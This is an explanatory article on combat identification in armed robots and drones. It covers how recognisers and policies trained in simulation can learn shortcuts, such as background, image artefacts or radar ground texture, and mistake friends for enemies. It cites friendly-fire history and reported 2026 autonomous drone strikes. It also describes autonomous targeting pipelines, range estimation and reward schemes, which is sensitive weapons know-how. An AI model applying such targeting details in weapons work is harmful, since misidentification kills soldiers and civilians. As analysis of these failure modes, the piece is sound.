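# How combat robots trained in simulation can mistake friends for enemies, and why tests miss it

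## What is friend-or-foe identification, and what does training in simulation involve?

Combat identification means deciding whether a detected object is friendly, hostile or neutral. Armies have always had to do this, and have always made mistakes. In September 1939, in the so-called Battle of Barking Creek, British Spitfires shot down two British Hurricanes. Mistakenly attacking one's own or allied forces is called friendly fire.

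Software now does part of the work of telling friend from enemy. A combat robot is an armed machine, on wheels, tracks or wings, whose software helps choose what to attack. Developers train that software on examples, some of which come from simulators, which are programs that draw artificial battlefields or play out artificial battles. The robot may learn a way of identifying friends and enemies that works in the simulator but fails outside it.

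There is no publicly known case of a simulation-trained weapon attacking its own side for this reason. The concern is based on related evidence from experiments with software that recognises military vehicles, studies of trial-and-error learning, and friendly fire by older automated weapons.

### From first sight to firing

Suppose an armed ground robot is watching a road junction at dusk when a tracked vehicle comes out of the trees 900 metres away. Four steps come before a shot: detecting the vehicle, recognising its type, judging its allegiance, and deciding to fire. A fault in any of them can lead to friendly fire.

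In detection, the software searches each camera frame for anything that looks like a vehicle or a person and draws a box around it. If the detector misses two friendly soldiers walking beside an enemy vehicle, the later steps have no information about them. The robot can then correctly identify the vehicle as an enemy, attack it, and kill both soldiers.

Recognition gives the box a type, such as a truck or a particular model of tank. Here the software might label a friendly Leopard tank as a Russian T-90. A wrong type can also put the object in the wrong place. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), an account by a Swedish company that makes drone software, describes a drone with no depth sensor that works out range from an object's apparent size and the known dimensions of its type. In the simplest camera model,

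$$\text{distance} = \frac{f \times H}{h}$$

where $H$ is the real height of the object, $h$ its height in the image and $f$ the focal length of the camera, with $h$ and $f$ both in pixels. A vehicle 3 metres tall that the software takes for a 2.4-metre type comes out a fifth too close, at 720 metres instead of 900. Fire directed at the computed position could hit whoever happens to be there.

Knowing a vehicle's type doesn't establish which side it belongs to. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72 tank, so a robot can correctly identify a T-72 and still wrongly label it hostile. Armies also capture each other's vehicles and change their own markings.

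The decision to fire depends on the label, the software's confidence in that label, the object's position and the limits the commander has set. A bad firing rule can make the robot fire when it shouldn't, even if identification is good. The robot may fire on objects labelled "unknown", or on a real enemy while a friendly patrol crosses the line of fire.

In a simple design, two pieces of software divide these steps. The recogniser turns sensor data into a label such as "hostile vehicle". The policy is the learned rule that turns what the robot perceives into actions, including firing. Designers can also leave a step out. Scaleout's drone has five modules, for reconnaissance, position estimation, target prioritisation, navigation to a target's last known location, and steering. It looks for three types of vehicle (a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle) and ranks what it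 finds with a weighted score. As Scaleout describes them, none of the modules determines whether a vehicle is friendly or hostile. Leaving this out is reasonable in a demonstration where every vehicle of the right type is a target. In a war where both sides drive similar radar trucks, the people who choose the search area would have to make sure it contained no friendly ones.

### Right and wrong labels

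A friend belongs to one's own or allied forces, and a foe belongs to the enemy's. Neutrals are everyone else, mainly civilians but also aid workers and the forces of countries outside the war. Not every foe is a lawful target, because the law of war protects enemy soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.

With three true sides and three labels there are nine possible outcomes:

| True side | Label: friendly | Label: neutral | Label: hostile |
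|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Correct | Wrong, but the robot should hold fire | False hostile: can end in friendly fire |
| Neutral | Wrong, but the robot should hold fire | Correct | False hostile: can end in an attack on civilians |
| Hostile | Missed enemy | Missed enemy | Correct |

A false hostile is a friend or neutral that the system labels as an enemy. A missed enemy is also dangerous, because it may kill the people the robot was supposed to protect. Most recognisers produce a score, and a designer sets the threshold above which an object is labelled hostile. Lowering the threshold catches more enemies but also creates more false hostiles. A single accuracy figure counts both errors together, so 95% accuracy on 100 objects could mean five missed enemies or five friends labelled as hostile.

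Many systems also allow the answer "unknown", which lets the robot avoid guessing as long as the policy treats it as a reason to wait or ask a person.

### Cooperative and non-cooperative identification

In cooperative identification, the friendly unit helps identify itself. The classic form is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which an interrogator sends a coded radio query and a transponder on the friendly aircraft, ship or vehicle returns the right answer. In one mode of Mark XII, a system that NATO countries use, the code changes from day to day, and the transponder replies only if the query passes a cryptographic check. Friendly units can also transmit their own locations, so that a headquarters or a robot can compare each new detection with a map of known friends.

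A valid IFF reply is strong evidence that an object is friendly, but the lack of a reply is poor evidence that it is hostile. The transponder may have broken down, the crew may have loaded the wrong code, or the object may be a light civilian aircraft that never carried a transponder. A friendly crew may also stay silent because replying can reveal its position. During the Second World War, British Mosquito aircraft carried a device called Perfectos that triggered the IFF sets of German aircraft and let the British crews home in on the replies. A robot that treated every silent object as hostile would therefore produce false hostiles even if its radio worked perfectly.

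Non-cooperative identification uses what a sensor can detect without the object's help: its appearance (shape, paint, heat), its movement (speed, route, formation) and its emissions, such as radar and radio signals. Unlike IFF, it can be applied to enemies and neutrals as well as friends. It matters most for weapons that operate under jamming or in radio silence, since a drone without a radio link gets no new position reports after launch. But the method needs a rule for inferring an object's side from its silhouette or route, and a modern recogniser learns that rule in training.

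### Rendered images for the recogniser

Training a recogniser requires a large set of correctly labelled images. The software guesses the label for an image, and the training program compares the guess with the correct label and slightly adjusts the software's internal numbers to make the same mistake less likely. After many rounds, the recogniser has a rule that fits the examples, but no person wrote that rule and it may not resemble the one a soldier would use.

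A simulator can produce both training images and their labels. The developer loads a three-dimensional model of a vehicle, places it in a scene, and chooses a camera position and lighting. The program then draws the picture and labels it automatically, because the vehicle in the scene has already been specified. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, used 2,250 simulated images, 150 for each of 15 military vehicle types. The program that made them varied the viewpoint, distance, tilt, surface texture and vehicle configuration. The labels were vehicle types, such as Leopard, M1 Abrams and T-90. To train a model to recognize allegiance, a developer would have to add a label for the side or write a table that assigns each type to a side.

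The main reason to train on simulated images is that real ones are scarce. For the same 15 types, Fokkinga and colleagues used 959 real photographs from the web and kept 449 of them for testing. Radar data are scarce too. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) deals with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms images from a moving platform; "synthetic" here does not mean that the images are simulated. MSTAR, a public collection of real SAR images, has 3,671 for training and 3,203 for testing, across ten vehicle types. A second public set, SAMPLE, pairs real measurements with simulated ones and has only 806 pairs for training.

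*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a 2026 review by Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues from Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes, reports that large, representative military datasets are often expensive or infeasible to acquire. Even when footage from active operations exists, it is often too sensitive to move and takes too long to label by hand, according to Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*. A game engine, by contrast, gives developers a nearly endless supply of images under conditions they can control and repeat, as *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025) points out.

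The simulated images help. Fokkinga and colleagues tested their detector on real photographs and scored it with mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 of how well it finds and names the vehicles. The detector scored 62.9 when trained on eight real photographs per vehicle type, and 77.8 when the simulated images were added. It scored 26.6 when trained on the simulated images alone, a sign of the simulation-to-reality gap, which is the loss of performance when a system trained on simulated data is used on real data.

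### Simulated battles for the policy

A policy needs practice at acting, and for that developers can use reinforcement learning: training by trial and error in which a reward scores the actions. The simulator presents a situation, the policy picks an action, the simulator works out what happens next and returns a number. The cycle then repeats, perhaps thousands of times in one battle and over a very large number of battles. The training program shifts the policy towards actions that led to high totals. In the usual notation it looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

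$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step of the battle, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many battles.

A hypothetical scoring scheme gives 10 points for destroying a hostile vehicle and subtracts 100 for hitting a friendly one and 1 for every minute that passes. The scheme contains only these numbers, with no instruction to spare friends, and the policy becomes whatever rule collects the most points in the battles the simulator happens to generate.

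Civilian developers use one simulator for both kinds of training. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) describes how CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on a game engine, has supplied automatically labelled street images for recognisers, and how researchers have also used it to train driving policies by reinforcement learning. Simulation is attractive for training weapons because an untrained policy begins by acting more or less at random, which would be too dangerous with live ammunition around real soldiers. When the policy hits a friend in simulation, the mistake uses only computing time.

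In both kinds of training, the simulator stores each object's true side, which a scenario designer or a program assigned. Developers can use that record to label images, to subtract the 100 points when the policy hits a friend, and later to grade the robot's answers in simulated tests. In the field, the robot has no such record and must rely on its sensors, whatever its operators loaded before launch, and the rule it learned.

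### Two weapons from 2026

Some armed drones can already select their own targets. In January 2026, a drone running Scaleout's software attacked an armoured engineering vehicle in a demonstration in Sweden for a munitions programme of the manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, someone pressed a button to start the system, and the drone searched for about 200 seconds, located several possible targets, ranked the engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The whole sequence took under 320 seconds and didn't need a communications link. People had set the limits of the mission, and a pilot stood by to take over. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone also relied on a map that people had drawn. When these accounts were published,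 NATO had not ordered the system and it had not been used in combat.

None of the accounts attributes the drone's skill to training in simulation. Scaleout announced a partnership with AI Verse, a French company that makes pre-labelled synthetic images of battlefields, but only in June, months after the test.

The other weapon, a Russian drone, killed three civilians, one of them a 19-year-old student, when it exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. Public knowledge of its targeting comes from an investigation that The New York Times published on August 24. Other outlets retold it, so their agreement adds no independent confirmation. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the Russian news outlet, the newspaper relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and investigators who had examined wreckage from this drone and others of the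 same Molniya model. They found cameras and small Nvidia computers, but no antennas for contact with an operator. One unencrypted computer held images of the terrain and code showing which kinds of object the system had learned to attack.

Digital Trends reports that people chose the petrol station and the software then picked the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks. The drone instead struck the wall of a neighbouring building. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, an article about the same investigation in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, cites Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. She says that if the findings hold up, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of self-targeting AI.

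The Polish article also contains the only suggestion that simulation played a part, and it comes from one drone expert. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute judged that the system was a preprogrammed tool "trained in virtual reality" to track particular objects. Those objects were most likely fuel tanks. None of these accounts describes the drone confusing one side with the other.

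## Why is it hard to read allegiance from a sensor?

A camera can record the shape of a tank's turret and the heat of its engine, but not which side the crew fights for. Whether the crew is friendly also depends on which side the observer is on, and it can change over time. A Ukrainian T-72 is friendly to a Ukrainian robot and hostile to a Russian one, although both robots would record the same image.

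A robot therefore has to infer allegiance from proxies, which are observable signs that usually go with belonging to one side. The main ones are vehicle type, markings, location, direction of travel, behaviour and the reply to an IFF query. Soldiers rely on them too. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment studied why American troops had killed so many of their own, and published the results as *Who Goes There* (1993). Its chapter *Avoiding Fratricide* (fratricide means friendly fire) notes that combatants rarely classify a target by appearance alone, and also use its location, its behaviour and their own recent experience.

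### The same tank on both sides

During the Cold War, vehicle type was a good proxy for allegiance because NATO and the Warsaw Pact used different weapons. It worked less well in the Gulf War. Syria, a member of the American-led coalition, had the same Soviet tanks as Iraq, and France, another member, flew the same French-made aircraft as Iraq.

Suppose a robot guards a road for an army that uses T-72 tanks, and so does the enemy. On Monday an enemy T-72 drives up the road, and the correct label is "hostile". On Wednesday its crew abandons it. The robot's own side recovers the tank, paints its own symbol over the enemy's, and drives it up the same road on Friday, when the correct label is "friendly". A thermal camera forms its picture from heat, so at 1,500 metres it may not show the new paint, and Friday's image can be identical to Monday's. A recogniser that uses only the image gives identical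 images the same label, so it must be wrong on at least one of the two days.

A sharper daylight camera could make the new symbol legible, so that the tank is labeled correctly on Friday. But suppose the enemy retakes the tank the following week and drives it back into battle before repainting it. The correct label is then "hostile", even though the image still shows the friendly symbol.

More training doesn't help with this. If a share $q$ of the vehicles that produce a certain image are hostile and the rest are friendly, the lowest error rate any image-only recogniser can reach on that image is

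$$\min(q,\ 1-q)$$

If 70 out of 100 such T-72s are hostile, labelling them all hostile is wrong for 30 of them, and labelling them all friendly misses 70 enemies. The most accurate score the recogniser can give each tank is a 70% chance of being hostile, so a robot that fires above 60% would fire on all 100 and a robot that fires above 80% would fire on none. To do better, the robot needs information from outside the image, such as a message that its own side recovered a T-72 on Wednesday.

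Other sensors sometimes supply that information. *Avoiding Fratricide* points out that two air forces may fly the same aircraft with different engines, weapons or radar frequencies. These differences help when each side bought its own version, but much less when one side has captured the other's equipment, because a captured tank keeps its engine and may keep its radio.

### Markings

Armies add markings to vehicles because soldiers can't reliably tell friend from enemy by shape alone. After the Gulf War, the United States and its allies developed combat identification panels, boards covered with tape that gives off little heat radiation. In a thermal sight that shows warm things as white, a panel appears as a dark patch on the vehicle. Nearly all coalition vehicles in the Iraq War carried them, usually on the sides and rear.

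A panel on a vehicle's side can't be seen from the front, and mud or baggage can cover it. A visible-light camera won't pick up the panel's heat contrast. The enemy can copy a panel or capture one along with the vehicle. A vehicle without a panel may belong to a farmer or to an ally who never received one.

The enemy can imitate any marking in this way once they know about it. *Avoiding Fratricide* notes that systems that look for signs of the enemy have the same problem, because an opponent who learns which characteristics a system uses will try to alter them.

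### Location, direction and behaviour

Soldiers normally assume that a unit approaching from the rear is friendly and one approaching from enemy territory is hostile. If all friendly units have orders to advance north, a vehicle crossing their path from east to west looks hostile. These rules work only while all friendly units are where they are supposed to be. In 1991, some American armoured personnel carriers got lost and cut across the direction of advance, and other American troops mistook them for Iraqis.

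The Office of Technology Assessment describes another case from that war, in which American tanks had stopped to let a second unit catch up. A radio check indicated that the whole second unit was behind them. Two Iraqi T-55 tanks crossed in front, and the Americans destroyed them. Minutes later two more armoured vehicles appeared, moving in the same direction as the T-55s. Their location, their direction and the radio report all suggested that they were Iraqi too. But a gunner noticed that the vehicles had hot wheels on the thermal sight, as American infantry fighting vehicles do, and called out to hold fire. They were the second unit's scouts, who had reported heading north but were driving west. In this case appearance was a better guide than the other proxies, so a robot can't solve the problem by always trusting context over the image.

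Behaviour is just as easy to misread. On another night, Iraqi infantry fired rocket-propelled grenades at American infantry fighting vehicles. American tank crews on the far side of a gentle rise mistook the explosions for the gun flashes of Iraqi tanks, fired back, and hit some of the American vehicles. Pilots use a rule called "guilt by association", which treats an aircraft flying in formation with a known enemy as an enemy. The rule is usually right, but it would label a friendly fighter chasing an enemy one as an enemy too.

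Knowing where friendly units are would prevent many of these mistakes. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a RAND analysis of 18 cases of friendly fire in mock battles at a US Army training centre, where lasers and sensors recorded who hit whom. To avoid the mistake, the shooter would have needed to know the location of a neighbouring friendly unit in half the cases, and of a single stray vehicle in another third. In the remaining sixth, the friendly vehicle was so close to the opposing force that only an IFF device could have identified it.

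### A missing reply

Friendly forces sometimes fail to answer an IFF (identification friend or foe) query. In 2003, a US Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado whose transponder had failed to identify it as friendly, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*.

A simple calculation shows how much silence can tell a robot. Assume that hostile and neutral aircraft never answer a military query and that 5% of friendly ones fail to. After a missing reply, the odds that the aircraft is hostile rather than friendly go up by a factor of

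$$\frac{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{hostile})}{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{friendly})} = \frac{1}{0.05} = 20$$

For hostile versus neutral aircraft, the same ratio is 1 divided by 1, so the odds don't change. Silence is fairly good evidence that an aircraft isn't a friend, but no evidence about whether it is an enemy or a civilian.

How defenders treat a silent aircraft depends on what they are defending. According to *Avoiding Fratricide*, the US Navy in wartime assumes that an aircraft approaching a carrier is hostile unless it shows that it is friendly, or at least not threatening, because one attacker that gets through can disable the ship. Fighters defending a large area assume an aircraft is not hostile until they have positive evidence that it is, since another layer of defence can still stop an intruder. A recogniser that outputs "hostile" for every silent aircraft therefore applies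 the Navy's rule for carriers, even if its designers didn't intend that.

Even a correct reply is only a proxy for allegiance, because it shows only that the transponder holds the current code. Coalition members have to share their codes, and if one later turns hostile, its aircraft will keep giving correct replies until someone changes the codes.

### Surrender, civilians and coalition partners

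Some designs would give the recogniser only two labels, "friendly" and "hostile". If an enemy soldier climbs out of a tank with both hands raised, "hostile" is still the accurate label for allegiance, but the law of war forbids an attack. Labelling the soldier "friendly" would prevent the shot, but the robot might then let the soldier walk unchallenged into the position it is guarding. The designer needs a separate judgement about whether an attack is permitted, which can change within seconds while allegiance stays the same.

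If a recogniser has only two labels, friendly and hostile, neither is correct for civilians. The two confidence scores have to add up to 100%, so whatever doesn't look friendly is labelled hostile. A farmer's tractor has no identification panel or transponder, and it doesn't resemble any vehicle in the friendly army. If the recogniser gives it a 20% chance of being friendly, it must give it an 80% chance of being hostile. With a third label for neutrals, a low friendly score no longer forces a high hostile one, but the robot must still tell a farmer's pickup truck from one carrying enemy soldiers.

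Coalition partners count as friendly, but they may have none of the features the robot associates with its own army. Syrian tanks in the 1991 coalition would have looked like enemy tanks to a recogniser that had learned what friends look like from pictures of American equipment. Countries can also join or leave a coalition during a war, and a partner may be an ally in one area but stay out of the fighting in another.

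### How well people do

Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24%, and caused 72 of the 467 nonfatal casualties. The Office of Technology Assessment found that in past wars, where researchers had examined casualties in detail, friendly fire made up at least 10% of them, so the 2% that military writers had long used as a rule of thumb was much too low. On the Pacific island of Bougainville in 1944, friendly fire accounted for 22 of 91 deaths in one set of autopsies.

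The 24% is a share of American deaths, not the rate at which soldiers misidentified what they saw. The 35 deaths equal less than 0.2% of the number of Iraqis killed, which was at least 20,000. Not all 35 resulted from mistaken identity. In its list of incidents, the Pentagon mentions incorrect identification for 11 of the deaths and attributes eight others to a missile that malfunctioned and a shell that burst early. Anyone who claims that a robot would do better than soldiers has to say which of these figures it would reduce.

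Equipment has improved, but these mistakes still happen. On March 2, 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, a US partner. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks. All six crew members survived. Later reports blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) cites a US official, quoted in The Wall Street Journal, who said the F/A-18's pilot fired three missiles.

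If those reports are right, a trained pilot misjudged an ally's aircraft that doesn't look much like an Iranian one. Wrong IFF codes or a malfunction could explain why there was no friendly reply, but in that case standard procedure would have been to look at the aircraft. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former US fighter pilot says that a switched-off transponder is "not a basis to engage". The Kuwaitis were on edge because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in their country the day before. In training exercises, gunners who have just come under air attack are more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on October 5, still listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses without giving a cause.

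On December 4, 2026, a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drone and missile attacks in the area. The pilot ejected and survived. In a preliminary assessment, CENTCOM attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", Slayton reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). The full investigation is ongoing, and it is unclear whether anything hit the jet. The Pentagon now officially calls friendly fire "incorrect targeting", according to Associated Press' *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). An unnamed US official in IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026) said that defending ships there means flying close to drones and missiles, so "it's hard to tell what's what". The official said near misses between friendly forces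 were common.

Ukrainian soldiers often don't know whose drone is overhead, and some attack it anyway. They shoot at any drone they see, jam every radio-controlled drone in range, or cut the fibre-optic cables that guide others, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, which summarises interviews by Business Insider. One soldier said that everyone in his unit carried scissors to cut the cables. Mykyta Rozhkov of the drone maker Frontline Robotics called friendly fire and friendly jamming one of the main causes of equipment losses at the front, but nobody has a total for these losses. Units warn their neighbours about planned flights, and the Ukrainian battle-management system Delta has a layer for tracking friendly drones. Shooting first can be a sensible rule when a mistake destroys a cheap drone and hesitation may get someone killed, but it would be much harder to defend if the approaching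 machine had a crew.

### Certain labels in the simulator

In a simulator, each object's true side is certain and usually stays the same throughout the battle. After a real battle, even the people who fought in it may not know who shot at whom. When the crew of the American cruiser Atlanta inspected their ship after night fighting off Guadalcanal in the Second World War, they found 19 hits from shells loaded with green dye, the colour used by another American cruiser, the San Francisco.

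If every training example has a known side, the recogniser is never trained on a case where the right answer is "nobody can tell from this". Unless the developer gives credit for "unknown", guessing always scores at least as well as withholding a label. A developer can add ambiguous cases by putting identical tanks on both sides, letting tanks change hands during the battle, and rewarding the recogniser for withholding a label when the evidence is missing. But someone has to think of each case and decide how often it should occur.

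In the simplest scenario, one side has Leopards and the other has T-90s. Vehicle type then always matches allegiance, so a recogniser that has learned only to tell the two tanks apart will label every tank correctly as friend or enemy.

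## How can a recogniser learn the wrong cue?

A recogniser can get a perfect score at telling Leopards from T-90s in a simulator without learning anything about tanks. If every simulated Leopard stands on a road and every T-90 stands among trees, the recogniser can tell them apart by their surroundings alone. A cue like this, which predicts the right label in training but not reliably outside it, is called a shortcut.

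Training favours any feature that reduces errors, whether or not the developer intended the recogniser to use it. If leaves appear in every picture of an enemy, they reduce errors as well as a turret does. Backgrounds also tend to fill most of the picture and be simpler than vehicles, which makes them easier to learn.

### A friend in the woods

Suppose a simulator always starts friendly vehicles on roads and hostile ones in woodland. A very simple recogniser could add up the evidence from the vehicle and from the background:

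$$s = a\,w_v\,v + w_b\,b$$

Here $v$ is +1 for a vehicle of the enemy's design and −1 for a friendly design, and $b$ is +1 for woodland and −1 for a road. The strength of the vehicle's signal relative to the background's is $a$, which might be 0.5 for a small, distant vehicle. Training sets the weights $w_v$ and $w_b$. The recogniser outputs $1/(1+e^{-s})$ as its probability that the vehicle is hostile.

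In the training images, $v$ and $b$ always agree. If both weights start at zero, each step of ordinary training raises $w_v$ half as much as it raises $w_b$, because the vehicle's signal is half as strong. If training stops at $w_v = 2$ and $w_b = 4$, an enemy in woodland scores 5, or 99.3% hostile, and a friend on a road scores −5, or 0.7% hostile. The recogniser labels every training image correctly.

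Now a friendly vehicle leaves the road and hides from drones under the trees. The vehicle contributes −1 to the score and the background contributes +4. The total is 3, which corresponds to an estimated 95% probability that the vehicle is hostile, so a robot that fires above 90% would attack.

More training on the same images would hardly help. Each correction is proportional to the probability the recogniser still gives to the wrong label, which falls from 50% at the start to 0.7% by the time the score reaches 5. By then, the shortcut has removed nearly all the errors the recogniser could have learned from to find out more about vehicles.

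LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that a small neural network, the type of software behind most modern recognisers, can learn the wrong cue. In their artificial problem, the true label depends on whether two features differ, so neither feature is useful alone. A third feature matches the label in almost every example. The network learns this third feature first, exponentially fast, and then makes little progress on the real rule. As the number of input features grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third feature matches the label and 0% on examples where it doesn't.

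The proof requires the exceptions to become extremely rare as the problem grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the exceptions stay a fixed share of the data, the network eventually learns the real rule but also keeps the shortcut.

Even a few training pictures that break the usual pairing of object and background can greatly improve a recogniser's accuracy on the hardest cases. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained a network on Waterbirds, a collection of pictures of waterbirds and land birds pasted onto scenes of water or land. In the full training set, 240 of the 4,795 pictures (5%) show a waterbird on land or a land bird on water. After ordinary training on the full set, the network was right 74.9% of the time on the combination of bird and background it found hardest, compared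 with 33.4% when those 240 pictures were left out. By analogy, a simulator that placed one vehicle in twenty on the other side's usual ground would probably produce a much safer recogniser than one that never did, though still not a reliable one.

Roder and Schweighofer also made a version with vehicles, using an image generator to draw sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in four settings (urban, highway, rural and off-road). Each type appeared in two settings in training and in the other two in the test. Ordinary training gave 37.9% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. On the worst combination of vehicle and setting, accuracy was only 9.5%.

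### Shortcuts in the image files

A shortcut can also come from how the images were made or saved. *What makes fake images detectable?* (2020) describes a classifier for telling real photographs from computer-generated ones. If the two sets were processed slightly differently, for example resized by different methods, the classifier learned those differences and appeared to work very well on new kinds of fake image.

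An army could create the same problem by accident. It may have design files for its own vehicles but only drone footage of the enemy's, so its developers train the recogniser on computer-generated images of friendly vehicles and real images of hostile ones. Anything typical of a computer-generated image then becomes a sign of a friend. On the battlefield every image is real, so the recogniser could label every vehicle hostile.

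A milder form of the problem can arise when developers use synthetic images to fill gaps in a real collection. According to *From Fake to Real* (2023), the recogniser can then link a label to the combination of a particular setting and signs that the image is synthetic. The paper proposes training on a balanced synthetic set first and on real images afterwards, so that the recogniser never learns from a mixture of the two.

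For the military vehicle detector described earlier, Fokkinga and colleagues adapted a separate image generator to each of 15 vehicle types, using as few as eight photographs per type. Any quirk of one generator would therefore appear only in generated images of one vehicle type, and the detector could learn the quirk as a cue for that type. Any harm this did in their tests must have been smaller than the benefit, because the generated images raised the detector's score on real photographs by up to 8%.

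### The story of the tanks and the weather

In a common version of the best-known story about a shortcut, the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs of a forest. The network got every picture right, including ones the researchers had held back, but did no better than chance on a new set. Someone then noticed that all the original tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and all the pictures of empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

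This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects many versions of the story, found no original source. The versions differ on the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the tank pictures were the sunny or the cloudy ones. *Detecting Tanks*, another attempt to trace the story, quotes a 1992 version that already calls it a "legend".

The story of a network that learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones instead of detecting tanks may have started with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He recalled attending a talk in the 1960s about a network that detected tanks, and objecting that one picture was obviously from a sunny day and the other from a cloudy day. He didn't report that anyone confirmed this. The talk may have been about a real project by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a paper on recognising tanks in aerial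 photographs in 1964. They didn't mention a failure in the paper, nor did Kanal in his later account, and the project's image processing removed differences in overall brightness.

The essay argues that the story exaggerates the problem. Developers now usually start with a network already trained on a million or more varied photographs, and they randomly brighten, darken, shift and crop the training images, so the network is unlikely to depend on brightness alone. This argument is reasonable for ordinary photographs, but military radar images are much scarcer, and something close to the legend has happened with them.

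In *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation* (2023), Geng, Xu and colleagues used pictures from the MSTAR radar collection. In the ready-made pictures that many researchers download, the ground around BRDM-2 scout cars was much brighter than the ground around 2S1 howitzers at one viewing angle. A network trained on these pictures scored 97.2%. When Geng and colleagues produced new test pictures from the raw radar data with the contrast evened out, the same network scored 65.3%. A network trained on evened-out pictures scored 88.5%. Changing the contrast also changes how the vehicles look, so the background may not explain the whole drop, but the drop is hard to explain unless the network relied partly on brightness.

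### Twenty years of doubts about MSTAR

The scout cars and howitzers were one case of a wider problem in MSTAR. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) explains that all the images of a vehicle type often have the same background. The scenes are all flat grassland, but the height, density and wetness of the grass affect the radar echo. A network can therefore learn to identify a vehicle by the grass around it, and still score well in testing because the test images show similar ground.

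*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) traces the discovery to 2004 and 2005, when Schumacher and colleagues showed that several recognition methods owed their high scores partly to the repeated backgrounds. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the ground alone, and it still identified the vehicle more than 40% of the time. Belloni and colleagues took a trained network with 98% accuracy and found that its accuracy fell to 33% when they blanked out the ground and to 27% when they blanked out the vehicle. These drops may overstate how much the network relied on each part of the image, because a network trained only on complete images can also fail when it sees an unfamiliar blank area.

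In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how much each part of a radar image contributes to a network's score for the correct vehicle type. They divided each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding ground, and replaced all three with faint noise. The three regions can be restored in six different orders. A region's Shapley value is the average amount by which restoring it raises the score, across all six orders.

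Across eight networks, the ground accounted for 27% to 50% of the total contribution, although every network got more than 92% of the test images right. Li and colleagues describe the training of one of these networks, and the ground's share rose early on. This fits LaBonte and Muthukumar's result that the network learns the shortcut first. The ground's share fell when Li and colleagues made the contrast between vehicle and ground similar for all vehicle types, but the larger networks still used the ground's texture.

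### Removing the vehicle from the picture

Shaya tested whether newer data and newer networks had solved the problem. The newer data came from ATRNet-STAR, a collection of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes. The paper that introduced it, *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), criticises MSTAR for its "pseudo-correlation between target and background".

Shaya trained separate copies of a modern network, ConvNeXt-Small, on whole images, on images with a square around the vehicle blacked out, and on images with everything outside such a square blacked out. The test images had the same masking as the training images, so the blank areas were familiar. Shaya repeated each experiment three times with different random starting points and averaged the results:

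| Test images | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes as in training | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

The network identified 73.3% of the vehicles correctly even though a black square covered the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The square was the same size for every vehicle, so the network could not use its size as a cue. In ATRNet-STAR the square's position varied, but a network trained on the position alone scored only 5.2%.

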